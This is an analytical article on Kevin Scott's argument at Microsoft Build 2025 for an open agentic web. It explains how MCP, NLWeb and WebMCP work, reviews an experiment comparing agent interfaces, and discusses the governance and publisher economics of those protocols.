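# Kevin Scott's case for an open agentic web at Microsoft Build 2025

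## What Scott said at Build 2025 and the problem he wanted to solve

Kevin Scott is Microsoft's chief technology officer. He previously ran engineering and operations at LinkedIn, according to Webex's *Systems & AI*. In May 2025, at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers, Scott argued that AI agents would be of limited use until they could reach websites and services through open, shared protocols.

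An agent, in this sense, is software built on an AI model that carries out a delegated task by using tools and changing things in other systems. It can book a hotel room, for example, rather than only describe the hotel as a chatbot would. Scott used "agentic web" to mean an internet in which agents reach content, services and other agents on people's behalf. He wanted it to be open, meaning that no single company would control the connections. A protocol is a shared set of rules that lets programs written by different parties exchange messages. Any browser can load a page from any web server, for example, because both follow HTTP. Scott backed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), published by the AI company Anthropic, which lets AI applications find and use outside tools and data. He also presented NLWeb, Microsoft's open project that lets people and agents ask a website questions in ordinary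 language.

### Four versions of the case

Scott made his case on four occasions and didn't say all the same things each time. On Sunday 18 May, the evening before the conference, he briefed reporters and analysts at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. GeekWire's *What AI can learn from the browser wars* (2025) reports that he said agents would reach their full potential only if they could "talk to everything in the world", and that models were quickly getting better at reasoning but still needed reliable ways to connect. *Microsoft wants AI 'agents' to work together and remember things* (Nellis, 2025) reports that he also complained about memory that evening, saying that most of what Microsoft was building "feels very transactional".

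The keynote the next morning presented the architecture through a definition of an agent, a layered diagram and the launch of NLWeb. The same day, The Verge published Nilay Patel's interview with Scott, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI can save the web*. It is the most revealing of the four because Patel kept asking whether any of this worked. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, also spoke to Scott on keynote day. Every's *Transcript* includes a forecast with a specific date and reports that Scott had been pushing for all of Microsoft's internal systems to use one standard protocol to communicate with all its agents. Evidently, agents had trouble reaching systems even where no rival company was blocking them.

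Microsoft's own slogan was the "open agentic web", which Microsoft (2025) described on the company blog as an internet where "AI agents make decisions and perform tasks on behalf of users". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, used the phrase too. In the opening keynote, Nadella (2025) spoke of moving from a few vertically integrated applications, in which one company owns the model, the application and the connections between them, to a platform on which any developer could build. After Scott left the stage, Nadella added that NLWeb would spread intelligence across many sites and loosen the hold of the services that had spent the previous 10 or 15 years aggregating other people's content. He also told developers that they would be the big winners, as CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025) reported.

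Scott and Nadella both used the phrase "open agentic web" on stage, but they covered different subjects. Nadella mostly explained what developers could build with Microsoft's products, while Scott explained why agents were less useful than the models inside them.

### The diagram, and a trip planned through it

Scott's slide had four layers, and a set of notes on the keynote, *Microsoft Build 2025*, records its wording. Agents were at the top. Below them was a runtime, the software that an agent runs in, with four named parts: memory, entitlements, actions and reasoning. The third layer was protocols, and its examples were MCP and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents communicate with one another. The bottom layer was "The World": the web, internet services and other agents.

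Suppose someone asks an agent to find flights and a hotel within a budget, book them, and add the dates to a calendar.

Without good reasoning, an agent's plan is wrong from the start. Another part of the keynote, not presented by Scott, included an example. A presenter asked the AI travel agent in an application called Vibe Travel where to ski in New Zealand in about eight months. The agent missed that eight months from May is January, which is summer there. After the presenter connected it to Bing search and a flight-booking interface, the agent got the season right and could go on to book flights.

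Without memory, the traveller has to explain the budget, the dislike of early flights and the problem with the noisy hotel again next time. Scott told Every that an agent's memory lasted through one task but might then disappear, which made it hard to delegate anything more complicated. In the keynote he called the existing remedies approximations. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and passes what it finds to the model. Another is to let the model take in more text at once. He wanted memory with both broad and precise recall, so that people could rely on what it retrieved.

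That costs money because it takes more computing power. Nellis reported that Microsoft was trying a cheaper method called "structured retrieval augmentation", in which the agent extracts short pieces from each turn of a conversation and builds a map of what the two sides discussed, so it doesn't have to go through the whole record every time. Microsoft had also released TypeAgent, an open-source attempt at the same problem. Scott hoped that an agent with such a memory could solve a problem once and keep the solution.

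Without actions, the agent can only recommend flights, and the traveller has to book them. Entitlements are permissions that specify which resources an agent may use and for whom. Without them, the agent either can't access the calendar or has access to far too much.

The protocol layer matters when the trip involves services that nobody has connected to the agent in advance. The Vibe Travel presenter had chosen one search engine and one flight interface, but a real traveller may want a small hotel that the developer has never heard of. The agent can open the hotel's website and click through it as a person would, but Scott agreed with Patel that this was brittle. Stratechery's *The Agentic Web and Original Sin* quotes Scott's keynote remark that agents "have to be plumbed up to the greater world". The upper layers don't help if the hotel refuses to deal with agents at all.

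The diagram also showed what Microsoft sells. Scott said the company would supply the runtime's components through Azure Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

### Were connections really the constraint?

Put together from the four occasions, the argument runs like this:

1. Models can already reason better than current products require.
2. To take on bigger tasks, agents need to remember things and to act in other people's systems.
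3. An agent can act only on services that it can reach, and it can reach few of them.
4. So missing connections, more than weak reasoning, now hold agents back.

Scott called the situation in the first premise "capability overhang", the gap between what models can do and what products use them for. He told Patel that he had perhaps overestimated how quickly people, even inside Microsoft, would make full use of the models. In the keynote he urged developers to try things they thought barely possible, because the models would improve and get cheaper so much within 12 months that the gap would otherwise widen.

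Scott's conclusion is a little stronger than his premises allow. By his own account, agents lacked at least two things, memory and connections, and a protocol would supply only the connections. It can give an agent a hotel's list of free rooms, but it can't make the agent remember that a traveller hates early flights. Scott was more careful when pressed, telling Patel it was a hypothesis that "action taking" was one of the things preventing more useful agents.

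Scott's best evidence was software development, where agents had clearly attracted users. He said this was because coding agents have a much narrower range of things to act on, and their builders had come close to covering it. If that is the only important difference between writing code and planning trips, his diagnosis looks good, because agents using much the same models succeed or disappoint depending on whether they can reach what they need.

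But software engineering was the only success. Patel went through the rest of the field (Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa Plus, and the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that operate a computer) and asked Scott whether he had seen anything that would definitely work. Scott said no, adding that outside software engineering and demos, "I haven't concretely seen the thing that works." He also said he chose to delegate little to agents in his own daily life, though he thought he could "smell it" with MCP. He was candid, but his only support for the diagnosis was one comparison and a hunch.

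A simpler explanation for the disappointing agents is that they made too many mistakes. If a trip takes ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole trip comes out right about 60 percent of the time. With twenty steps, that falls to about 36 percent. Connecting the agent to more services doesn't by itself raise these success rates, and it may tempt people to delegate longer tasks.

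Scott came close to granting this. He described developers who try a model, find it right about 30 percent of the time, and shelve the idea. He advised them not to wait too long before trying again, because models improve quickly. That may be good advice, but it relies on better models rather than better connections.

A year later, Scott explained coding's lead differently. In *5 Ways We're Confusing AI Capability and AI Reality*, Scott (2026) said that models improve fastest where feedback is quick and automatic. A model writes code, other programs check whether it compiles and passes its tests, and the results are used to improve the model. There is no comparably quick and automatic check for whether an agent has booked the wrong week. Coding therefore differs from travel in at least two ways, and Scott's 2025 comparison can't show which matters more.

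The two explanations overlap, since an agent with a proper connection makes fewer mistakes of some kinds. Google (2026), in *15 updates from Google I/O 2026*, used the example of a multi-city vacation to promote WebMCP, a draft browser interface that lets a webpage declare actions an agent can call directly, and promised "greater reliability" from it. Google has an interest in promoting WebMCP, but the claim is plausible because a function that accepts two dates leaves less to guesswork than a pop-up calendar designed for people. The skiing mistake is a borderline case because it looks like poor reasoning, but a search connection was enough to fix it.

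Patel raised another possibility. The heads of other agent companies had told him that the key was orchestration, which means dividing up a task, sending each part to a suitable model or tool, and combining the results. Scott replied that it wasn't either/or. This seems right, and Microsoft was working on both. That same morning, Nadella had shown several agents working together to onboard a new employee. Patel also said that the industry had already got pretty far with orchestration. If so, and general-purpose agents still didn't work, that slightly supports Scott's case.

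The Siri example counts against Scott, because apps already had a way to connect to Siri and it wasn't enough. Apple's App Intents framework let apps offer their actions to Siri. According to Patel, it ran into trouble over business models, since developers would rather have users in their apps, where they can sell them things, than have Siri use the apps for them. Scott answered that agents of this kind are hard to build in a vertically integrated way. That may be true of Apple, but developers would still have the same reason to hold back.

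### The forecast, a year on

Most people in 2025 used AI synchronously, typing a request, waiting, and then doing something with the answer. Scott told Every that "by next year" people would be handing agents long tasks and turning to other things. The agent would call many systems, wait for them, combine the replies, perhaps repeat this several times, and eventually report back with "here's as far as I got. Now it's your turn."

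For programmers, the prediction had largely come true already. That morning, Nadella assigned a feature request to GitHub's coding agent and continued the keynote, and a colleague later opened the finished draft. The risky part of the prediction was that everyone else would adopt the habit.

By Build 2026 Microsoft had a product for it. Microsoft's *Microsoft Build 2026* page (2026) listed the introduction of "Autopilots" among the keynote's main items, and its *Watch Satya Nadella on a No Priors x Latent Space crossover special* (2026) described them as long-running and named one of them, Scout. A launch is good evidence of what a company expects to sell, but weaker evidence of how people handle their errands.

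Scott spoke to about 150 people in San Francisco on 1 June 2026, the evening before that keynote. His own example of working with agents was again from programming. On a flight back from Japan, he had built an app for chatting with his teenage children in memes, getting through 65 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) on the way. He said that the coding he now did with agents hadn't been possible the previous November. He also said that nobody would let software do work fully autonomously until it was trustworthy. That remark is consistent with his 2025 forecast, in which the agent hands the work back to a person. Still, he probably wouldn't have made it if handing over long tasks had become ordinary outside programming, so his forecast was right about code but premature about other work.

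Scott said the capability overhang was still there, smaller in some places and larger in others. In 2025 he had put memory and connections first among its causes. In the later talk, as Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality* describes it, he listed regulation, slow-moving organisations, human psychology, the difficulty of measuring value and the need for oversight, and said there was "no silver bullet". He still included connections, saying that many companies kept their systems out of agents' reach and that much of the work ahead would look like plumbing. But even among Microsoft's own developers, about 100,000 people working in the one field where agents clearly succeed, the tools were spreading more slowly than he had hoped.

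## How MCP and NLWeb work, and how far they resemble HTTP and HTML

Scott told Patel that people had latched on to MCP as "the moral equivalent of HTTP for the agentic web", and that he thought of NLWeb as "kind of like the HTML layer". HTTP and HTML let anyone publish a page that anyone else can read, so this is a large claim, and whether it holds depends on what MCP and NLWeb do.

### A hotel search through MCP

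The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application the person is using, and it coordinates the AI model. For each outside service, the host runs a client, a small component that communicates only with that service. The client connects to an MCP server, a program that offers the service's tools or data. The server may run on the user's own computer, to give access to files, or on the internet. The host keeps the full conversation, so a hotel's server should get the dates it needs but not the rest of what the traveller said.

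Suppose a small hotel runs an MCP server, and the traveller's agent already has its address. The search then goes like this:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs that the tool accepts. The hotel might offer a tool called `search_rooms`, which takes an arrival date, a number of nights and a number of guests.
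3. The host gives these descriptions to the model together with the traveller's request. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the call to the server. Without its housekeeping fields, the call might look like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_rooms",
            "arguments": {"arrival": "2027-01-14",
                          "nights": 3, "guests": 2}}}
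```

5. The server searches the hotel's booking system and returns the free rooms. The model reads the result and decides what to do next.

The call may fail, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification allows for errors that a model can fix. In one example, the departure date is in the past. The server replies with an error that states the date must be in the future and gives today's date, so the model can correct the call and try again. A server can also request something it lacks, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

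A booking usually takes several calls that have to be linked, and the specification suggests doing this with an identifier. In its shopping example, one tool creates a basket and returns the basket's number, which the model must include whenever it adds an item. A hotel could handle a half-finished reservation the same way.

### "Just a bunch of APIs"?

Patel asked Scott whether this was "just a bunch of APIs by a different name". An API (application programming interface) is a set of calls that one program offers to others. Scott more or less accepted the description and said that simplicity was "a definite feature".

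He conceded a little too much. To use an ordinary API, a developer reads the hotel's documentation and writes code for that hotel. An MCP server supplies the documentation at the moment of use, in a form a model can act on, so nobody has to write code for each hotel. The shared format also saves work. Connecting ten agents to a hundred services separately takes up to 1,000 integrations. With a common protocol, it takes 110 pieces of software, one for each agent and one for each service.

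But Patel was right about what lies underneath, since an MCP server often just passes the call to an API the company already has. MCP also standardises how a call travels more than what it contains. One hotel may offer `search_rooms` with an `arrival` date while another offers `find_availability` with a `check_in` date, and the model has to infer that they do the same job. The specification also warns that two servers may each offer a tool called `search`.

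The A2A Project describes MCP as a way to use tools with structured inputs and outputs, and A2A as a way for independent agents, which often can't see each other's inner workings, to collaborate as peers. A traveller's agent can use a tool to look up available hotel rooms, but if a party of twelve keeps changing its plans, the agent may do better to negotiate with an agent run by the hotel. The boundary isn't sharp, since a tool can have a language model behind it, as NLWeb's does.

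### A recipe search through NLWeb

R.V. Guha designed NLWeb, which launched soon after he joined Microsoft. Microsoft's *Introducing NLWeb* credits him with creating RSS, a format for feeds of new articles, and Schema.org, a vocabulary websites use to label their contents for machines. A recipe page, for example, can use Schema.org to label the recipe's name and cooking time. Sites added such labels largely so that search engines could read them, and NLWeb now uses them too. According to the NLWeb repository, more than 100 million sites use Schema.org, RSS or similar formats.

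A site sets up NLWeb by loading its labelled records into a vector database, which stores each record with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Records about similar things have similar numbers, so a search for "festival sweets" can find a recipe for barfi that contains neither word. According to the repository, most working sites are expected to connect NLWeb to their live databases, because copies go out of date, which is a bigger problem for hotel rooms than for recipes.

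iunera's *NLWeb's AI Demystified*, a software company's walkthrough of the prototype, follows the query "Find vegetarian recipes for Diwali" from a visitor who has already asked about Indian festival recipes. Several calls to a language model come first, and most can run at the same time. One checks whether the question suits a recipe site. Another looks for anything worth remembering, such as a standing instruction from the visitor. A third rewrites the question so that it makes sense without the earlier conversation. Glama (2025) has a clearer example of why this is necessary: a visitor asks for dinner-party recipes and then types "Only vegetarian options".

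NLWeb next turns the rewritten question into an embedding, and the database returns the recipes whose embeddings are closest to it. Some of these might be poor matches, such as a lamb dish for Diwali, so a language model ranks them by how well they answer the question. The site then returns the best ones as Schema.org recipe records, which in iunera's example include "Vegetarian Diwali Samosas".

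A person sees these records as a list on the site. An agent gets them through MCP by calling a tool named `ask` with a question as input. Cloudflare's *NLWeb* service crawls a customer's site and sets this up, with one address for people's questions and another for agents' requests.

NLWeb's *Control Flow, Programming Model* describes dozens of model calls per request. Each call handles a narrow question, and ordinary code keeps final control over what appears. On a property site, for example, one call checks whether the visitor has given a location and a price range, and drafts a question if either is missing. When NLWeb returns a plain list, the items are therefore the site's own records. The model can rank them badly or miss the best one, but it can't invent new ones. That protection is weaker when a visitor asks for a summary or when the model adds outside knowledge, such as geography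 in Microsoft's example of a restaurant search.

NLWeb does much less to help an agent act. The control-flow document recommends more traditional designs for transactions, which "cannot afford the ambiguity inherent in natural language". An agent might find a hotel through `ask`, but it would reserve the room through a separate MCP tool. Scott complained in 2025 that agents could take too few actions, and MCP addresses that problem more directly than NLWeb, the product he was launching.

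### An experiment with four shops

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, tested how much the interface matters. They set up four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers taken from real websites and gave agents 91 tasks. These included both precise searches, such as finding every offer for a particular processor, and vague ones, such as finding compact keyboards suited to working remotely on a laptop. The agents also had to find the cheapest offers, fill shopping carts and check out. The researchers ran each agent with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

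The HTML agent clicked links and filled in forms, using a text outline of each page. The retrieval agent searched a single index of pages crawled from all four shops and bought things through functions the researchers supplied. The MCP agent called each shop's own tools, whose names and formats differed from shop to shop. The NLWeb agent asked each shop questions in ordinary language and received Schema.org records.

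The main measure was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of returned products that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of correct products that the agent returns). F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a perfect answer scores 1. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and that AI companies charge for. The results below are averages over the four models.

| Interface | F1 | Tasks exactly right | Tokens per task | Time per task |
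|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 57% | 241,000 | 291 seconds |
| Retrieval | 0.77 | 68% | 47,000 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 140,000 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,000 | 53 seconds |

Clicking through HTML pages was the slowest and least accurate method on average, which supports Scott's view that agents need proper connections. But the gain in accuracy came mostly from precise searches and purchases. On precise searches, F1 rose from 0.77 with HTML to 0.90 with MCP and 0.92 with NLWeb. On vague searches, MCP did slightly worse than HTML (0.59 against 0.63) and NLWeb slightly better (0.66). NLWeb was no better than HTML at finding the cheapest product.

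The agents' mistakes help explain this. Steiner and colleagues examined the errors of two of the models and found that MCP and NLWeb agents chose wrong products much more often than they missed right ones. Most of the wrong products were close to the right ones, such as a kit of memory sticks instead of a single stick of the same capacity. Agents also sometimes read "more than" as "equal to". A better connection doesn't fix these errors, so the experiment gives some support to both poor access and agents' own mistakes as explanations for why agents disappointed.

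The HTML agent, which clicks through web pages, completed every cart and checkout task when it used GPT-4.1. No other combination of model and interface did so. With GPT-5, the HTML agent completed only two-thirds of these tasks.

The comparison between MCP and NLWeb mainly tested whether a common way of asking and a common format for answers help an agent. It didn't test the dozens of model calls in Microsoft's implementation of NLWeb, because both sets of shops used the same embedding search. Using NLWeb instead of MCP made little difference to accuracy but halved token use. Nearly all of that saving came from two models. Claude Sonnet 4 used about 232,000 tokens per task with MCP and 46,000 with NLWeb, and GPT-5's use fell by about half. Token use fell very little for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini.

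The retrieval agent did best overall, and it searched an index instead of the shops themselves. One query to the index covered all four shops, whereas the MCP and NLWeb agents needed at least four, one for each shop. When introducing the interview, Patel raised the hope that websites with good search of their own might make big central indexes unnecessary. The need to query each site separately is a problem for that hope, because an agent can't query millions of shops in turn.

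The simulated shops were also unusually favourable to agents. They didn't block crawlers and had no commercial reason to steer an agent towards a more expensive product. The researchers had written working MCP servers for all four shops, and the agents knew in advance which shops to try. The experiment therefore can't show whether real shops would build such interfaces, and Steiner and colleagues call widespread adoption uncertain because of the extra work. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones probably click more accurately, which would narrow the gap in F1. The savings in time and tokens would probably last longer, since the HTML agent needed 23 steps for an average task.

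### Where the analogy holds

HTTP sets the rules for sending requests and responses on the web. A browser sends a request that names an address and a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something, and the server returns a status code and some content. A typical page is written in HTML, which marks headings, forms and links so that any browser can display the page and let people use it.

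Like HTTP, MCP leaves the content to the people at each end. Scott stressed that the protocol does not specify what a site should offer or how it should charge, and that a developer can set up a server without anyone's permission.

MCP has become more like HTTP since Scott compared them. In the earlier design, an MCP client and server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number that the client had to repeat in every later message. This tied the client to the machine that issued the number, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate notes. Each HTTP request is independent of earlier ones, which is one reason busy websites can spread their traffic over many machines. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of July 2026 dropped the handshake and the session, so any of a service's machines can answer any request. Servers can also specify how long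 a list of tools stays valid, much as websites do for pages that browsers store.

Messages to a remote MCP server travel inside HTTP, so MCP is a layer on top of HTTP and doesn't do the same job. MCP is also much less uniform. A browser needs only a few methods to use every site on the web, while each MCP server has its own tools, which a model must interpret.

NLWeb supplies some of the missing uniformity, because its `ask` tool works the same way on every site and the answers share a vocabulary. This is the best reason to accept the repository's slogan that "NLWeb is to MCP/A2A what HTML is to HTTP." NLWeb is also fairly easy to adopt, as HTML was. Patel had heard that Tripadvisor's team first looked at it on a Wednesday and was showing it to the company's leaders the following Tuesday, though Scott said a few minutes later that this took one day.

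HTML is a format, while NLWeb is mostly a running service. A web publisher can save a page as a file and have a cheap server hand out copies, but the operator of an NLWeb site has to maintain a database and pay for dozens of model calls each time someone asks a question. The part of NLWeb most like HTML is Schema.org, which is older than NLWeb and already used in ordinary web pages.

The comparison is weakest on links. Any HTML page can link to any other, and people and search engines found their way around the web by following those links. An NLWeb site answers from its own records, which may include web addresses but don't direct an agent to other NLWeb sites that might have a better answer. The agent must first learn which site to ask. MCP's new `server/discover` request doesn't solve this, because an agent needs a server's address before it can use the request to find out what that server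 can do.

Developers have begun to work on closing this gap. The NLWeb repository now includes AgentFinder, a service that finds NLWeb agents across the web and sends them questions. Agentic Resource Discovery, a draft specification from June 2026, addresses the same problem. With either approach, if millions of sites publish descriptions of what they offer, someone must collect the descriptions and decide which to show an agent first. This would take less work than indexing every page on the web, but the result would still be a central index, and its operator would have some of the power that search engines have now.

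### WebMCP, and the case for staying on the page

WebMCP avoids much of this problem because its tools belong to an ordinary webpage. An agent can reach the page through a link or a search engine, as a person would, and then call the functions the page declares. This reduces guesswork. It also saves tokens, as Jones (2026) points out in *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP*, because the agent has less need to process screenshots or the page's underlying structure. Jones also warns against confusing WebMCP with MCP. A hotel that adopts WebMCP adds functions to its booking page, whereas one that adopts MCP sets up a server that agents can use without opening the page.

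Microsoft's Edge team and Google introduced WebMCP in 2025, according to slides by Zhao for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. In the slides, Zhao recommends keeping as a fallback the older method, in which an agent looks at the page and clicks.

WebMCP was still a draft in August 2026, and its backers were arguing with the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposed web standards. Dominic Farolino, one of WebMCP's developers, worried that the group would reject the design for making too little use of HTML's own semantics, the labels that mark what each part of a page is for. He asked the group for evidence that better-labelled HTML would be enough for agents without a separate set of tools. He argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all settled on MCP for calling tools, and had even more trouble getting agents to operate pages designed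 for people.

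## Scott's argument for open protocols, and who would pay

Scott wanted agents to connect to the web through an open protocol that anyone could join. Microsoft could instead have signed deals with a few hundred large services, and most travellers would still have found a hotel. He had three reasons for preferring an open protocol. First, a web owned by one company can be no better than that company's ideas. Second, a simple protocol that everyone adopts beats a better one that few adopt. Third, sites will want to join because an open protocol lets them set their own terms, though he said he was least sure of this.

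### If a browser maker had owned the web

In the keynote, which Stratechery quotes at length, Scott described a "thought game" he plays, imagining that an early browser maker had vertically integrated and come to own the entire web. Everything on it would have been "dictated by the limits of their imagination", and he thinks the result would have been dull. He said the real web is interesting because many millions of people add to it.

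Microsoft came closer than anyone to running this experiment. In its report on the press briefing where Scott told the story, GeekWire noted that the company had faced antitrust scrutiny in the 1990s for building Internet Explorer into Windows, and that critics had accused it of trying to control the web through proprietary protocols. After winning most of the browser market, Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and took five years to release version 7.

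That fits Scott's story, though a lack of competition may explain the delay better than a lack of imagination. Microsoft's engineers did have ideas. In 1999 they shipped a component, built for the web version of Outlook, that let a page fetch new data without reloading. Google didn't need Microsoft's permission to use the same technique, and later found some of its best uses in Gmail and Google Maps.

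Successful closed platforms are the obvious counterexample. In the interview for Every, Dan Shipper suggested that Apple's App Store gains security by giving up some innovation. Scott replied that this "might be a false dichotomy", and mostly defended the security of open systems. But the App Store is also a problem for his thought experiment. Apple owns the phone, the operating system and the store, yet it didn't think up most of the apps. A platform's owner can benefit from other people's ideas by letting them build apps, and still keep a veto over the results. This control has drawbacks. For example, Apple kept emulators of old game consoles out of the store until 2024, and it takes up to 30 percent of many digital sales. But the platform is still much less limited than it would be if it contained only its owner's ideas.

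Scott dislikes gatekeepers. He told Every that some of the "middle layers" of recent years contribute little to the person who makes a thing or the person who wants it. When he started in mobile advertising, he told Patel, the only way to reach phone users was to negotiate with a phone company for a place on its menu, an arrangement he called "barbaric". But the phone companies lost that control largely to two app stores, which were also gatekeepers, though better ones.

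MCP's record is better evidence for Scott's argument. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written for the protocol's second birthday, lists some of the things people had connected to it. One developer wanted to make music by voice while looking after a baby, and built a server for the music program Ableton Live. Others connected industrial robots, and someone built a bridge to the NEC PC-98, an old line of Japanese computers, which a large company would be unlikely to commission.

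### Ubiquity over design

Scott told Patel that, in a number of conversations inside Microsoft, people had said MCP wasn't exactly what they would have chosen. His answer was "yeah, but it kind of doesn't matter". He said the simplest solution that everybody can adopt wins, because "ubiquity is the thing that really matters".

A simple example shows why he might be right. Suppose agents and services each split evenly and independently between two protocols. Only half of all possible pairs of agent and service can then communicate. A better design would have to make each connection twice as useful to make up for the split, and few improvements to a message format are that large. Developers can support both protocols, but that requires the extra work that a common protocol was supposed to save.

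Everyone could get stuck with the mistakes in whichever protocol spreads first. MCP has partly avoided this, since its maintainers removed the awkward session design in July 2026, when the protocol was already in wide use. It is less clear that they can repair its security as easily.

Microsoft backed the choice at Build 2025 by announcing support for MCP in GitHub, Windows 11, its Dynamics 365 business software and three of its tools for building agents. Microsoft and GitHub, which it owns, also joined MCP's steering committee. They contributed to a new authorization specification, which lets people use their existing sign-ins to give agents access to their data, and designed a registry service for listing MCP servers.

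Patel said that in the late 1990s, someone would announce a standard, Microsoft would produce a proprietary Windows version, and the original would disappear. Scott said he had no power to make anybody adopt an open protocol, and that Microsoft was "just a voice out here". This understates the influence of a company that can put a protocol into Windows, but Microsoft did depart from the behaviour Patel described by supporting Anthropic's design.

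Developers have since adopted MCP widely. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million monthly downloads of its software development kits (the code libraries for building clients and servers), up from more than 90 million a year earlier. The number of downloads isn't the number of developers, since automated systems may fetch the same library every time they rebuild a program. But use has grown too, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level.

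The foundation gives no starting figure, so it's hard to know how useful that is. In its example, someone preparing for a meeting asks ChatGPT to check a calendar, Slack messages, emails and Google Drive. That person already has an account with each service, but the traveller has no account with a small hotel they've never heard of. In December 2025 there were about 10,000 published MCP servers, while more than 100 million websites used Schema.org or similar formats. The comparison is rough, because one server can cover many shops and the number of servers has probably grown a lot since. But MCP seems to have spread first as a way to connect software people already use, and only later, if at all, as a way to reach the wider web.

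### Who governs MCP, and why Microsoft likes it open

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's two creators at Anthropic, was still a lead maintainer a year later.

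This meets Scott's definition of openness, since no single company controls the protocol. Rivals also work on it together. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, an extension that adds interactive displays to MCP clients. The Agentic AI Foundation credits its own neutral governance for that partnership, which is a plausible explanation, though the foundation has an interest in promoting it.

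When the foundation launched, though, the companies with the most at stake were mainly those that build agents or sell things to people who do, and few publishers whose pages the agents would read were members. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named eight platinum members at its launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bloomberg was the only founding member at any level with a large newsroom. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members by October 2026, including the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada.

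Scott acknowledged Microsoft's commercial interest in open protocols. He told Every that the company makes agents, which need things to connect to, and that, even more importantly, it is a platform company. Developers who build agents on Microsoft's platform pay for its tools and computing power, so Microsoft gains when anybody's agents become more useful.

Microsoft also has less to lose from openness than some rivals. Google's Chrome dominates browsing, while Microsoft gave up its own browser engine and now builds Edge on Google's open-source Chromium. A company without a strong position in browsers or phones would naturally prefer that nobody own the connections. Scott's argument could still be right, but Microsoft's position suggests it will be keener on openness where it's weak than where it owns something scarce, such as Bing's index, one of only two main indexes of the web by Patel's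 count.

### What became of NLWeb

NLWeb has done much worse than MCP by Scott's own test of ubiquity, even though its launch partners included Tripadvisor and O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and sells training courses. In its announcement, O'Reilly complained of "large centralized gatekeepers" that take content and send back less and less traffic, and called NLWeb "a bold attempt to reverse that trend". Installation wasn't much of an obstacle either, since Cloudflare's *Make Your Website Conversational for People and Agents with NLWeb and AutoRAG* describes a one-click setup.

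Interest on GitHub was modest. Developers were still updating the main NLWeb repository in March 2026, ten months after the launch, but only about 6,200 users had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking it. Nobody had starred AgentFinder, the companion project meant to help agents find NLWeb sites. Stars are an imperfect guide to use, since a site can run NLWeb without leaving any trace on GitHub, and figures for live NLWeb sites are hard to find. Still, these numbers are small for something that was supposed to be the HTML of the agentic web.

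WebMCP has gained stronger backing. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products by August 2026. If ubiquity matters more than design, Microsoft may have to set NLWeb aside, as Scott's colleagues had to do with their preferred alternatives to MCP.

### Will sites join on their own terms?

Patel's main objection was about money. Websites traditionally let search engines read their pages in return for visitors, and made money from those visitors through advertising or subscriptions. AI products increasingly answer users' questions themselves, so fewer people visit the websites. Agents could reduce visits further, because an agent can read a page and report back without the person seeing it. Patel asked what would make it worthwhile to open a site to agents.

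Scott replied that MCP leaves this to the site, which decides what to offer and what to charge. He floated several possibilities:

- A publisher could let an agent in only if its user has a subscription.
- A site could give some things away to attract agents, and earn money from advertising or from a charge on each resulting sale.
- A reviewer could offer agents a teaser, much as search engines show snippets, and hope that the agent sends its user to the full review.

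The subscription idea is the most solid because it charges people who are already willing to pay. The teaser relies on the old bargain, which fails for the reason Patel gave if the agent's summary is good enough. Advertising to agents is harder to picture, since an agent has no attention to catch, although a shop might well pay for a sale an agent brings in.

Patel asked how to keep people building for the web as visits from Google declined. "I don't know, honestly," Scott said. He then described the small Shopify store he runs on the side, where most referrals came from social media and he had made no sales through organic search. He admitted that this didn't answer the question. The store also isn't a very good test of Patel's worry, because a shop gets paid whether a person or an agent places the order.

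Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, rightly distinguished sites that sell something from sites that depend on advertising. Agents could bring more business to Tripadvisor, which sells hotel rooms, and O'Reilly, which sells courses, but not to a site that depends on advertising. A recipe site demonstrates NLWeb well, but it is in the second group, and would pay for dozens of model calls to answer an agent that never looks at an advertisement.

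Scott also gave sites a more forceful reason to join. If people come to rely on agents, he said, anything an agent can't reach will "turn invisible" to them, and they'll find another way to get what they want. He may be right, but this undermines the promise that sites will set their own terms, because a site that becomes invisible to users when it refuses has little power to bargain. A publisher with exclusive reporting can still set a price, but a site whose lasagne recipe resembles a thousand others probably can't, whatever the protocol allows.

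### Thompson's proposal, and the payment systems of 2026

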